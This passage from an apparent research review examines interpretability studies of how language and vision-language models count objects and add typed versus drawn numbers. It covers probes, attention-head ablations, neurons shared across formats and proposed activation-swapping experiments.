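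$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

where z_i is the vector for one of the 361 points on the board and f is 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise. The hidden number was correct even for boards with 120 stones. The model also uses these vectors. When Pang and colleagues masked between one and five of the tokens that the classifier had marked as black stones, on boards within the training range, the answer fell by exactly that number.

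The researchers conclude that the model represents the quantity and fails only when it has to turn it into a word or numeral. But the probe shows only that the encoder represents each stone. The researchers do the adding themselves when they sum the classifier's decisions, so the model may never have computed a total of 75.

Their other evidence is a comparison task in which the model judged whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests some sense of quantity beyond the training range, but a rough estimate might be enough if the unequal pairs differed widely.

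Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, had similar trouble on smaller boards. Its accuracy fell sharply above 5 stones and was close to zero by 15, but the hidden number from its encoder was off by less than 0.1 on average. Probes for the stones stayed more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the decoder. So both models fail after the encoder has represented the stones, either when combining them or when outputting the total.

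In this case, images change more than how numbers are read. Pang and colleagues argue that models represent quantity separately for images and text, partly because counting in each relies on largely different attention heads. This seems to conflict with the shared geometry that Juan and colleagues reported in Gemma 4 12B, but they used pictures of numerals, kept only problems that the model solved in both forms, and examined finished results. A model could represent 75 the same way for images and text once it has read or computed the number, yet be unable to form that representation from a picture of 75 stones.

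### Heads for vision and heads for mathematics

If reading and calculating use different components, disabling one group should leave the other ability intact. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, tested this with 1,409 questions divided into 5,744 smaller steps. They labelled each step with one of eight functions, including object recognition and mathematical reasoning. They then trained a classifier on each attention head's output to predict which function a step required. They treated the 10% of heads whose classifiers most accurately identified a function as the heads for that function.

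Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 66% of the mathematical steps right when the researchers disabled randomly chosen heads, and none when they disabled the same number of its mathematics heads. They also disabled the mathematics heads for 200 questions from CLEVR-Math, which asks about adding and removing simple objects in a picture.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% | 0% |
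| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70% | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 20% | 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 14% | 13% |

The results for the three models that started at 20% or less are not very informative, because those models could hardly do the task to begin with. Of the others, two lost nearly all their ability and one lost 11 points. Jiang and colleagues report that disabling the mathematics heads mainly caused arithmetic errors and left visual abilities largely intact, which would support a separation between reading numbers and doing arithmetic with them.

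Other results make the separation less convincing. Experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-3B disabled heads for earlier functions and tested later mathematical steps that the model had originally answered correctly. The model got only 27% of these steps right without the heads for basic visual features, and 17% without the heads for recalling facts in language. A lack of visual information could explain the first result, but recalled facts should matter less for arithmetic. Perhaps this model breaks down easily when it loses any group of active heads.

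A head's output can also indicate that a step is mathematical even if the head does no mathematics. Jiang and colleagues didn't study MLPs, which do most of the adding in text-only models. Disabling a mathematics head may only prevent the numbers from reaching the neurons that add them, so these experiments can't show whether the same neurons add typed and drawn numbers.

### Moving a number from text into an image

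A more decisive experiment would replace one of the numbers before the model adds it. For example, researchers could give the model a picture of 17 + 62 and, separately, the typed sum 61 + 35. While the model is working on the picture, they would replace its representation of 62 with its representation of 35 from the typed sum. If the model can use the new number, it will answer 17 + 35 = 52. The original answers are 79 and 96, so the model must have added one number from the picture and one from the text after the replacement.

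| Answer after the move | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 52, with no adjustment | Later layers accept typed and drawn numbers in the same form |
| 52, but only after a rotation | The numbers share an arrangement but lie along different directions |
| 79 | The model can't use the typed number there, or has already used the 62 |
| 96 | The researchers moved a finished result |

The final position is the best place to try this, because a digit in a picture has no single token that matches a typed digit's. Researchers would first have to find the directions that represent the second number there. They could use distributed alignment search again, but reward swaps that change only that number. For the typed sum 17 + 62, a swap with 61 + 35 would have to give 52, the sum of 17 and 35. They would do the same for drawn sums, fit a rotation between the two sets of directions, and test it on numbers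 left out of the fit.

In Llama-3-8B, the answer becomes readable at about the depth where the numbers reach the final position, so there may be no layer where researchers could intervene after both numbers arrive but before the sum begins to form. In that case, they could replace only the outputs of the attention heads that bring the second number to the final position, leaving the rest of the vector there unchanged. In Gemma 4 12B, they would have to intervene well before layer 35, where simple classifiers can first detect the result.

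Moving numbers between two typed sums, and between two drawn ones, would show how well the method works when the form doesn't change. If the method produced the intended answer in 80% of typed cases, 75% of drawn cases and 70% of mixed cases, the later layers would be treating the two forms as nearly equivalent. Moving numbers from a drawn sum into a typed one should also work.

An answer of 52 wouldn't prove that the same components add both kinds of number, since a separate adder for images might also accept typed numbers. To test this, researchers could replace the activations of the neurons that matter most for typed sums with those from a sum that has a different answer, while the model finishes the mixed sum. They would then repeat the test on the same number of neurons that matter only for drawn sums. If the first replacement changes the answer from 52 and the second doesn't, typed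 and drawn numbers probably share an adder. The opposite result would point to a separate adder for images. Using activations from a real sum instead of zeros would make it harder for a backup route to take over unnoticed.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Juan and colleagues came closest by applying changes from typed problems to drawn ones, but they changed the result after layer 43, when the model had finished adding. Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between circuits without moving any numbers from text to images, and Salazar and colleagues moved information only between pictures.

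## Whether the circuits carry over to counting, other formats and other models

Researchers found the circuits for drawn arithmetic using similar-looking problems, mostly short expressions in black text on a white background. The same components may not matter when a model reads a word problem or counts objects, and another model may have different components. Most tests of whether the circuits carry over come from text-only models, where researchers can rewrite a sum as a story or a line of code without changing the numbers or the answer. The evidence from images is mainly about counting.

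### Symbols, word problems and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem is written in symbols, in words and in Python. The study covers Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, which all have one token for each number up to 999. It identifies the neurons using only problems that the model solved.

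For each format and operation, they ranked the MLP neurons at the final position in layers 16 and above. They chose 2,000 candidates per layer with a gradient-based estimate, patched each one to measure its actual effect, and kept the top 200. Neurons on the lists for all three formats make up the shared circuit.

For addition in Llama-3-8B, this circuit has 784 neurons. If it comes from the full lists, with 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, the three lists share about a quarter of their neurons. Random lists of that length would share less than one neuron on average. The overlap was highest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew, so the formats tend to share the most important neurons.

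Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations of all other neurons in these layers with averages over many problems. Their performance score for addition and subtraction came close to the full model's when roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were kept intact, while the scores for multiplication and division recovered more gradually. To test necessity, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations. The score fell rapidly, whereas replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

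The faithfulness score can be high even when the model gives the wrong answer, because it is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. This ratio is 1 for the full model on every problem it solves. Suppose that, with only the shared neurons left, the right answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong one has 20, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If the ratio for the fully ablated model is 0.4, the faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83, even though the model now gives the wrong answer. The experiments also left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they test only the last part of the computation.

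Naganna and colleagues found pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of failures, but activations from code gave less consistent results. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

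Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, the answer becomes readable in these same layers, so the copied activations may already contain it. If the model solves 17 + 35 in code but not in symbols, copying activations from the successful run would push it towards 52 whatever had gone wrong earlier. The repair shows that the late layers can use an answer in the same form from either format, but the original mistake could still have come from attention heads that brought the wrong number to the final position.

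Copying activations from a problem with different numbers would help to settle this. If activations from 14 + 22 made the model answer 36, they would be carrying a result. Naganna and colleagues included mismatched problems in their design, but they discuss results only for matched problems and random neurons.

They also checked whether the shared neurons follow the same rules in each format, using the categories from the work on heuristics. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons they could classify had exactly the same categories in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. For the other operations, it was between 20% and 25%. A neuron can belong to several categories, and many of the remaining neurons matched partly.

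### Different routes to the same neurons

The way numbers reach the final position carries over less well. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama-3-8B add three numbers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over problems that have the same token in the same place. The vector for "42" then still represents 42 in an addition problem, but contains no information about the other numbers in the prompt.

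In the next two layers, the final position could attend to every token. After that, it had to finish the calculation without further input from the other tokens. This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solved. Mamidanna and colleagues then tried the same restrictions on two-number problems in other formats.

| Prompt | Addition: right answers kept | Subtraction: right answers kept |
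|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of" or "The difference of" | 100% | 100% |
| A direct question | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add" or "If you subtract" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The full model solved over 99% of the word problems and code, so the restrictions caused the failures in the bottom two rows. These failures are compatible with the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues found, because they left the early layers and attention alone. In code such as "a = 17; b = 35; print(a + b)", the model may copy the 17 to the later "a" before the final position collects it. The restricted model can't make that copy, even if the same neurons would add the numbers.

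A much smaller model is a clear example of this arrangement. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, where results wrap around to 0 after 58. Some problems used numbers directly, and others used variables such as b, whose value was given earlier in the sequence as "b 17". Attention found each variable's value and moved it to the final position, where a single MLP block did the addition for both kinds of problem. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adding part and tested it on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% right.

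The toy model shows that training can produce a single adder that receives numbers in several ways. But its variables stand for ordinary number tokens, so the adder gets the same vectors whichever way they arrive. A 17 in an image reaches the decoder as visual tokens, which a vision-language model would have to learn to convert before the same adder could use them.

### Why the overlap figures are hard to compare

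Nikankin and colleagues found that the typed and drawn circuits overlapped by 38% at the final position, which they describe as partial overlap, and by much less elsewhere. The raw overlap may be similar for the shared neurons in Llama-3, although the two results seem to contrast. If the three lists for addition contain 3,200 neurons each and have 784 in common, their intersection over union must be between 10% and 18%, which is lower than 38%.

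That comparison isn't fair either, because fewer components will be common to three formats than to two, and the studies also differ in most other respects.

| | Naganna and colleagues | Mamidanna and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Late MLP neurons at the final position | Routes between positions | Heads and neurons at all positions |
| Operations | Separate | Separate | Mixed |
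| Number tokens | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | Single digits |
| Problems used | Only those the model solved | Only those the model solved | Also some it got wrong |
| Measure of success | Logit of the right answer, relative to the highest | Right answers | Logit difference between two first digits |

Some of these differences favour Llama, such as searching separately for each operation and excluding wrong answers. Naganna and colleagues also left out the positions where typed and drawn circuits differ most.

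A better comparison would use one procedure on one vision-language model, with the same sums in symbols, words, code and pictures. If the circuits for symbols and word problems overlapped by 40% at the final position, and those for symbols and pictures by 38%, then switching from symbols to pictures would change the circuit about as much as switching to words. If the overlap with word problems were 80% instead, switching to pictures would change the circuit much more.

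### Counting dots

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, studied counting in pictures that contain no numerals. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose decoder has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each. In pictures of at most ten objects, the model counted black dots on a white background correctly 76% of the time and coloured polygons 54% of the time. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's last layer, pictures with up to four dots formed separate groups, while pictures with more dots overlapped. The model seems to recognise small quantities precisely and estimate larger ones.

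To trace the count through the decoder, Che and colleagues used 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. They patched one group of tokens at one layer at a time and checked whether the answer changed to the count in the other picture.

Replacing the visual tokens had a strong effect before layer 15. From layer 15 on, their influence dropped sharply, while the influence of the final position rose and peaked at layer 23. Che and colleagues therefore place the shift from the visual tokens to the final position in layers 15 to 22. The correct number first appeared among the ten most likely tokens at the final position between layers 19 and 26, and was the most likely token in the last two layers.

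The count takes more layers to reach the final position here than typed numbers did in Llama-3-8B, where two layers were enough. The question's tokens had almost no effect, which suggests that the count goes directly from the visual tokens to the final position. This seems to differ from drawn arithmetic, where Nikankin and colleagues found important components at the question's tokens.

In InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, influence passed from the visual tokens to the final position of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens also lost their influence, but the final position didn't gain it. LLaVA-1.5-7B counted the dots correctly in only 24% of pictures, so it may never have learned this step properly.

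### Reading the output of a single head

Che and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time and classed a head as important if patching it changed the logit difference between the two counts by more than 0.05. Of the 784 heads, 43 met this threshold. To find out what these heads contribute, the researchers developed HeadLens, which translates a single head's output into words.

An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_O. HeadLens keeps the output h_i of head i and sets the others to zero:

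$$\tilde h_i = [\,0,\dots,0,\;h_i,\;0,\dots,0\,], \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}\big(U\,T(\tilde h_i W_O) + c\big)$$

The product of h̃_i and W_O is what head i adds to the residual stream. T, a linear map plus a constant, converts this vector into the form the model uses after its last layer. U and c turn the result into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the most likely tokens are "three" and "3", the head probably contributes the number three.

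For HeadLens, Che and colleagues train one map, T, for each layer, using the combined output of all its heads and the model's final prediction. An earlier method, AttentionLens, trains a separate map for each head to produce the model's final answer, which can make almost any head appear to encode that answer. On pictures of polygons, the top token matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time with AttentionLens and 15.7% with HeadLens, averaged over all heads.

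HeadLens has a milder version of the same problem, because its maps are also trained to match the final prediction. In the comparison with AttentionLens, the maps were trained on 2,000 counting pictures, so they may be biased towards numbers. The decoded words suggest what a head does, but the evidence that it matters comes only from the patching.

With the two methods, Che and colleagues describe four kinds of head:

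| Kind | Where | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Attend to objects; their outputs decode to colours and shapes |
| Cross-modal routing | Mostly layers 18 to 24 | Attend to the image; their outputs decode to numbers |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers | Attend mostly to text; their outputs often decode to the answer |
| Awareness | One head each in layers 23 and 26 | Respond to how hard the count is, or to whether there is any object |

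One head in layer 26 directs only 3.4% of its attention to the image but has the largest effect of any head. Its top token is the right count in 55% of pictures, so it probably collects a number that earlier layers have moved out of the image. The awareness head in layer 23 produces words such as "unnecessary" when there is one dot, and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" when there are many.

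The categories aren't sharply separated. In the main text, a routing head's output must decode to numbers, but the appendix describes routing heads as not directly encoding numbers and uses thresholds for attention and accuracy. The paper's example of a routing head, in layer 19, meets both the attention threshold for routing and the accuracy threshold for aggregation, so it may do both jobs.

### What counting shares with other visual tasks

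Che and colleagues also looked for the 20 most important heads in several other tasks, by replacing each head's output with its average. They report that counting shares more than 33% of its critical heads with tasks that require more reasoning, but very few with naming colours. Two lists of 20 would have at least 10 heads in common if the 33% is an intersection over union, as in their comparison chart, or at least 7 if it is the share of one list. Two random lists would share about half a head on average.

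They also trained the model to count better, using only 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons. The method fine-tuned the attention layers, encouraged certain layers to attend to the objects, and sharpened the attention of the counting heads. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.36 percentage points on unfamiliar counting pictures and 1.54 points on three general benchmarks, including one for visual mathematics. The gains on these benchmarks were 1.93 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.93 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

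Ordinary fine-tuning alone produced more than half of the counting gain in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about two thirds of the general gain. The fine-tuning changed attention in every layer, so we can't tell from the improvement which components the tasks share.

Two results count against the idea that training on dots helps elsewhere by improving early vision, which almost any visual task needs for finding objects. Naming colours also requires early vision, but the heads important for it are mostly different. And when Che and colleagues trained the model to name colours and shapes, its average score on the general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points. That training used different settings and fewer pictures, so it isn't a perfectly matched control, but the result makes a general benefit from extra visual training less likely.

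The shared heads could still do something more basic than counting. The 20 most important heads for the dot pictures are all in layers 16 to 26, where the model moves information to the final position and prepares its answer. Counting and visual mathematics questions often have numerical answers, unlike questions about colour. Some of the shared heads may therefore help to write a number regardless of where it came from, and others may carry many kinds of visual information.

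Che and colleagues didn't test whether counting uses the components that add written numbers. They also focused on attention heads, although MLP neurons do most of the adding in text-only models. Pang and colleagues found that counting in text and counting in images relied on largely different heads, which suggests some separation.

A direct test could use four inputs with the same answer: a picture of three dots, a picture of the numeral 3, a picture of "1 + 2" and the typed sum "1 + 2". Heads that matter for all four probably help write the answer. A neuron that matters for the dots and both sums, but not for the numeral, would be a much better candidate for a part that combines quantities. Researchers would need to repeat the test with other numbers to avoid mistaking a neuron that responds only to three for one that adds.

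### Six months after August

Text-only models reuse addition for questions that don't look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could in principle count six steps round it.

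Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving information between prompts, again with distributed alignment search. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Conversely, when they inserted the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. The model had often added correctly even when it gave the wrong month. When they inserted results from months questions it had answered wrongly, it produced the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", in 63% of cases.

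Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues disabled all the other neurons in the layer instead, accuracy was still 86%. The 28 include all the neurons that matter for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for hours. These 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but no group has a period of 7 for weekdays or 12 for months.

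The neurons may also supply the multiplication needed to rotate a dial, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J. Neurons in Llama have one built in:

$$\text{activation} = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h)$$

Here h is the input vector, g and u are two sets of weights, and SiLU is a fixed function. In questions about hours, one neuron uses g to detect starting times that are multiples of 5, and u to detect intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. It therefore responds to "six hours after 15:00". About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between g and u in this way in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In ordinary sums, all 28 mix the two inputs, so this simple account doesn't fit the task it should explain best.

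Another result is relevant to the experiment that moved a typed number into a drawn sum. When Feucht and colleagues replaced only the starting month or only the interval just before the MLP in layer 18, the model combined the new value with the unchanged one in over 95% of cases. For ordinary sums, this worked only about 60% of the time. So in a text-only model, both quantities can be present at the final position before the model combines them, though the point where this happens is harder to find for sums.

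If Llama can convert "August" into an 8 for its adder, a vision-language model could plausibly do the same with a drawn 8. But Feucht and colleagues didn't test images, and they say one can't assume the mechanism exists in models other than Llama-3.1-8B. Juan and colleagues' work gives another reason for caution, since waves matter less in Gemma 4 and the replication in Ministral left out the rotation test.

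### Similar numbers in different models

One reason to expect similar circuits is that models learn similar representations of numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and models that aren't transformers. They also found them in older word embeddings that don't come from a language model. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same waves, probably because people write round numbers more often.

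A model can have these waves without being able to use them. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tried to predict a number's last digit from its embedding with a linear classifier. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. Kappa was 85% for a transformer and close to 0 for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had a stronger wave with a period of 10.

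For example, suppose an embedding consists of one entry, the sum of a number's tens and units digits. On average, this entry is higher for numbers ending in 6 than for those ending in 5, so it contains a wave with a period of 10. But the entry is 9 for both 36 and 45, so it can't be used to tell their last digits apart. If the entry were instead the units digit plus a hundredth of the tens digit, it would be 6.03 for 36 and 5.04 for 45, and the last digit would be easy to read.

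The training data, the type of network and the training method all affect whether the useful version develops. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to its frequency, the waves remained but the classifier did no better than chance. When they kept the sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, kappa for the last digit fell from 85% to 29%. The model evidently learns the useful version partly from the words around each number.

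Tokenisation also matters when a model learns only from sums. Models that split nine-digit numbers into groups of three digits consistently developed useful waves, because each group in the answer is a sum that returns to 0 after 999. When each number was a single token, the representations varied with the random starting point and the training method.

Two models could therefore have the same waves but different circuits, and a model could still add correctly with different waves. These experiments also used only text, so they don't show that different vision-language models represent drawn numbers in the same way, or that any of them represents typed and drawn numbers in the same way.

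### A model that adds one column at a time

Restricting what the model has to do is another way to make arithmetic general. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic on a sheet of drawn digits. At each step, the model receives a picture of only three cells and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software then writes down the output and moves to the next part of the sheet.

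For 17 + 35, the model first receives 7, 5 and no carry, and outputs 2 with a carry of 1. It then receives 1, 3 and the carry, and outputs 5. Addition has only 242 possible views, because each of the two cells contains one of ten digits or a blank, and the carry is either 0 or 1. Multiplication, division and the other procedures bring the total to 2,446.

Mohsenvand checked all of the views and found no errors. He also proved that, if the software is correct and each step depends only on the current view, a model that makes no errors on these views will make none on numbers of any length. If a step can also depend on earlier steps, as in ordinary written-out reasoning, no finite set of tests can guarantee this.

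Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in a comparison on sums and products, with sums of up to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 and Claude Opus 5.5 216. Without the extra training, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved at most 23.

The guarantee covers the model's outputs and doesn't identify the components that produce them. The system also performs a simpler task than a model that answers 52 by processing the whole expression at once. It has learned a table of one-column sums, and the software supplies the procedure for combining them.

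It could still be a very good subject for circuit research. Addition has only 242 inputs, so researchers could test a proposed circuit on all of them. They could also train the model on typed versions of the same columns and check whether disabling the neurons it uses for drawn columns makes it worse at typed ones.

### Cases that remain untested

The studies of drawn arithmetic leave several common cases open. For some of them, the closest evidence comes from text or from accuracy scores.

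| Case | Closest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Shared neurons repaired 80% to 85% of failed products in Llama-3-8B | Whether drawn products have their own circuit |
| Long numbers | Sketchpad adds them column by column | How a model adds long drawn numbers without intermediate steps |
| Handwriting | Circuits and directions found with printed characters | Whether handwriting changes anything after the digits have been read |
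| Charts | A feature in Gemma-3-4B that is active near the 3 on an axis | Whether the model uses such features to add values from a chart |
| Written-out reasoning | High accuracy when models first copy out printed equations | Which components matter at each written step |
| Frontier models | Accuracy scores and, for some text models, internal analyses | Whether larger vision-language models have similar circuits |

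Addition circuits seem least likely to carry over to multiplication. On a dial with ten positions, adding 8 always turns the hand by the same amount, but multiplying by 8 turns it by an amount that depends on where it starts. For example, 2 goes to 6 and 3 goes to 4. A mechanism that only turns the hand by a set amount for each number can't do this. In text, Llama-3-8B kept 71% of its right answers for products and 85% for sums when limited to the restricted routes of Mamidanna and colleagues. The circuits drawn by Nikankin and colleagues combine the operations, so they don't show how products and sums differ.

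Written-out reasoning may matter most in practice, because people usually let a model work through a problem. Once the model has copied "17 + 35" from the picture, it could use the same circuit it uses for typed arithmetic. To test this, researchers could let the model copy the expression and then replace the visual tokens with those from a picture of "17 + 45". If the answer stays 52, the model is adding the numbers it wrote down, but if it changes to 62, the model is still using the picture during the addition.

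Frontier models are harder to study because outside researchers generally can't patch the activations of closed ones. Anthropic analysed its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the sum in that study was typed rather than shown in an image. The scores in the *Sketchpad* comparison don't show whether models can add two long numbers in a single pass, because the models could use up to 32,768 tokens of output for each problem and may have worked out even a correct 300-digit sum in steps.
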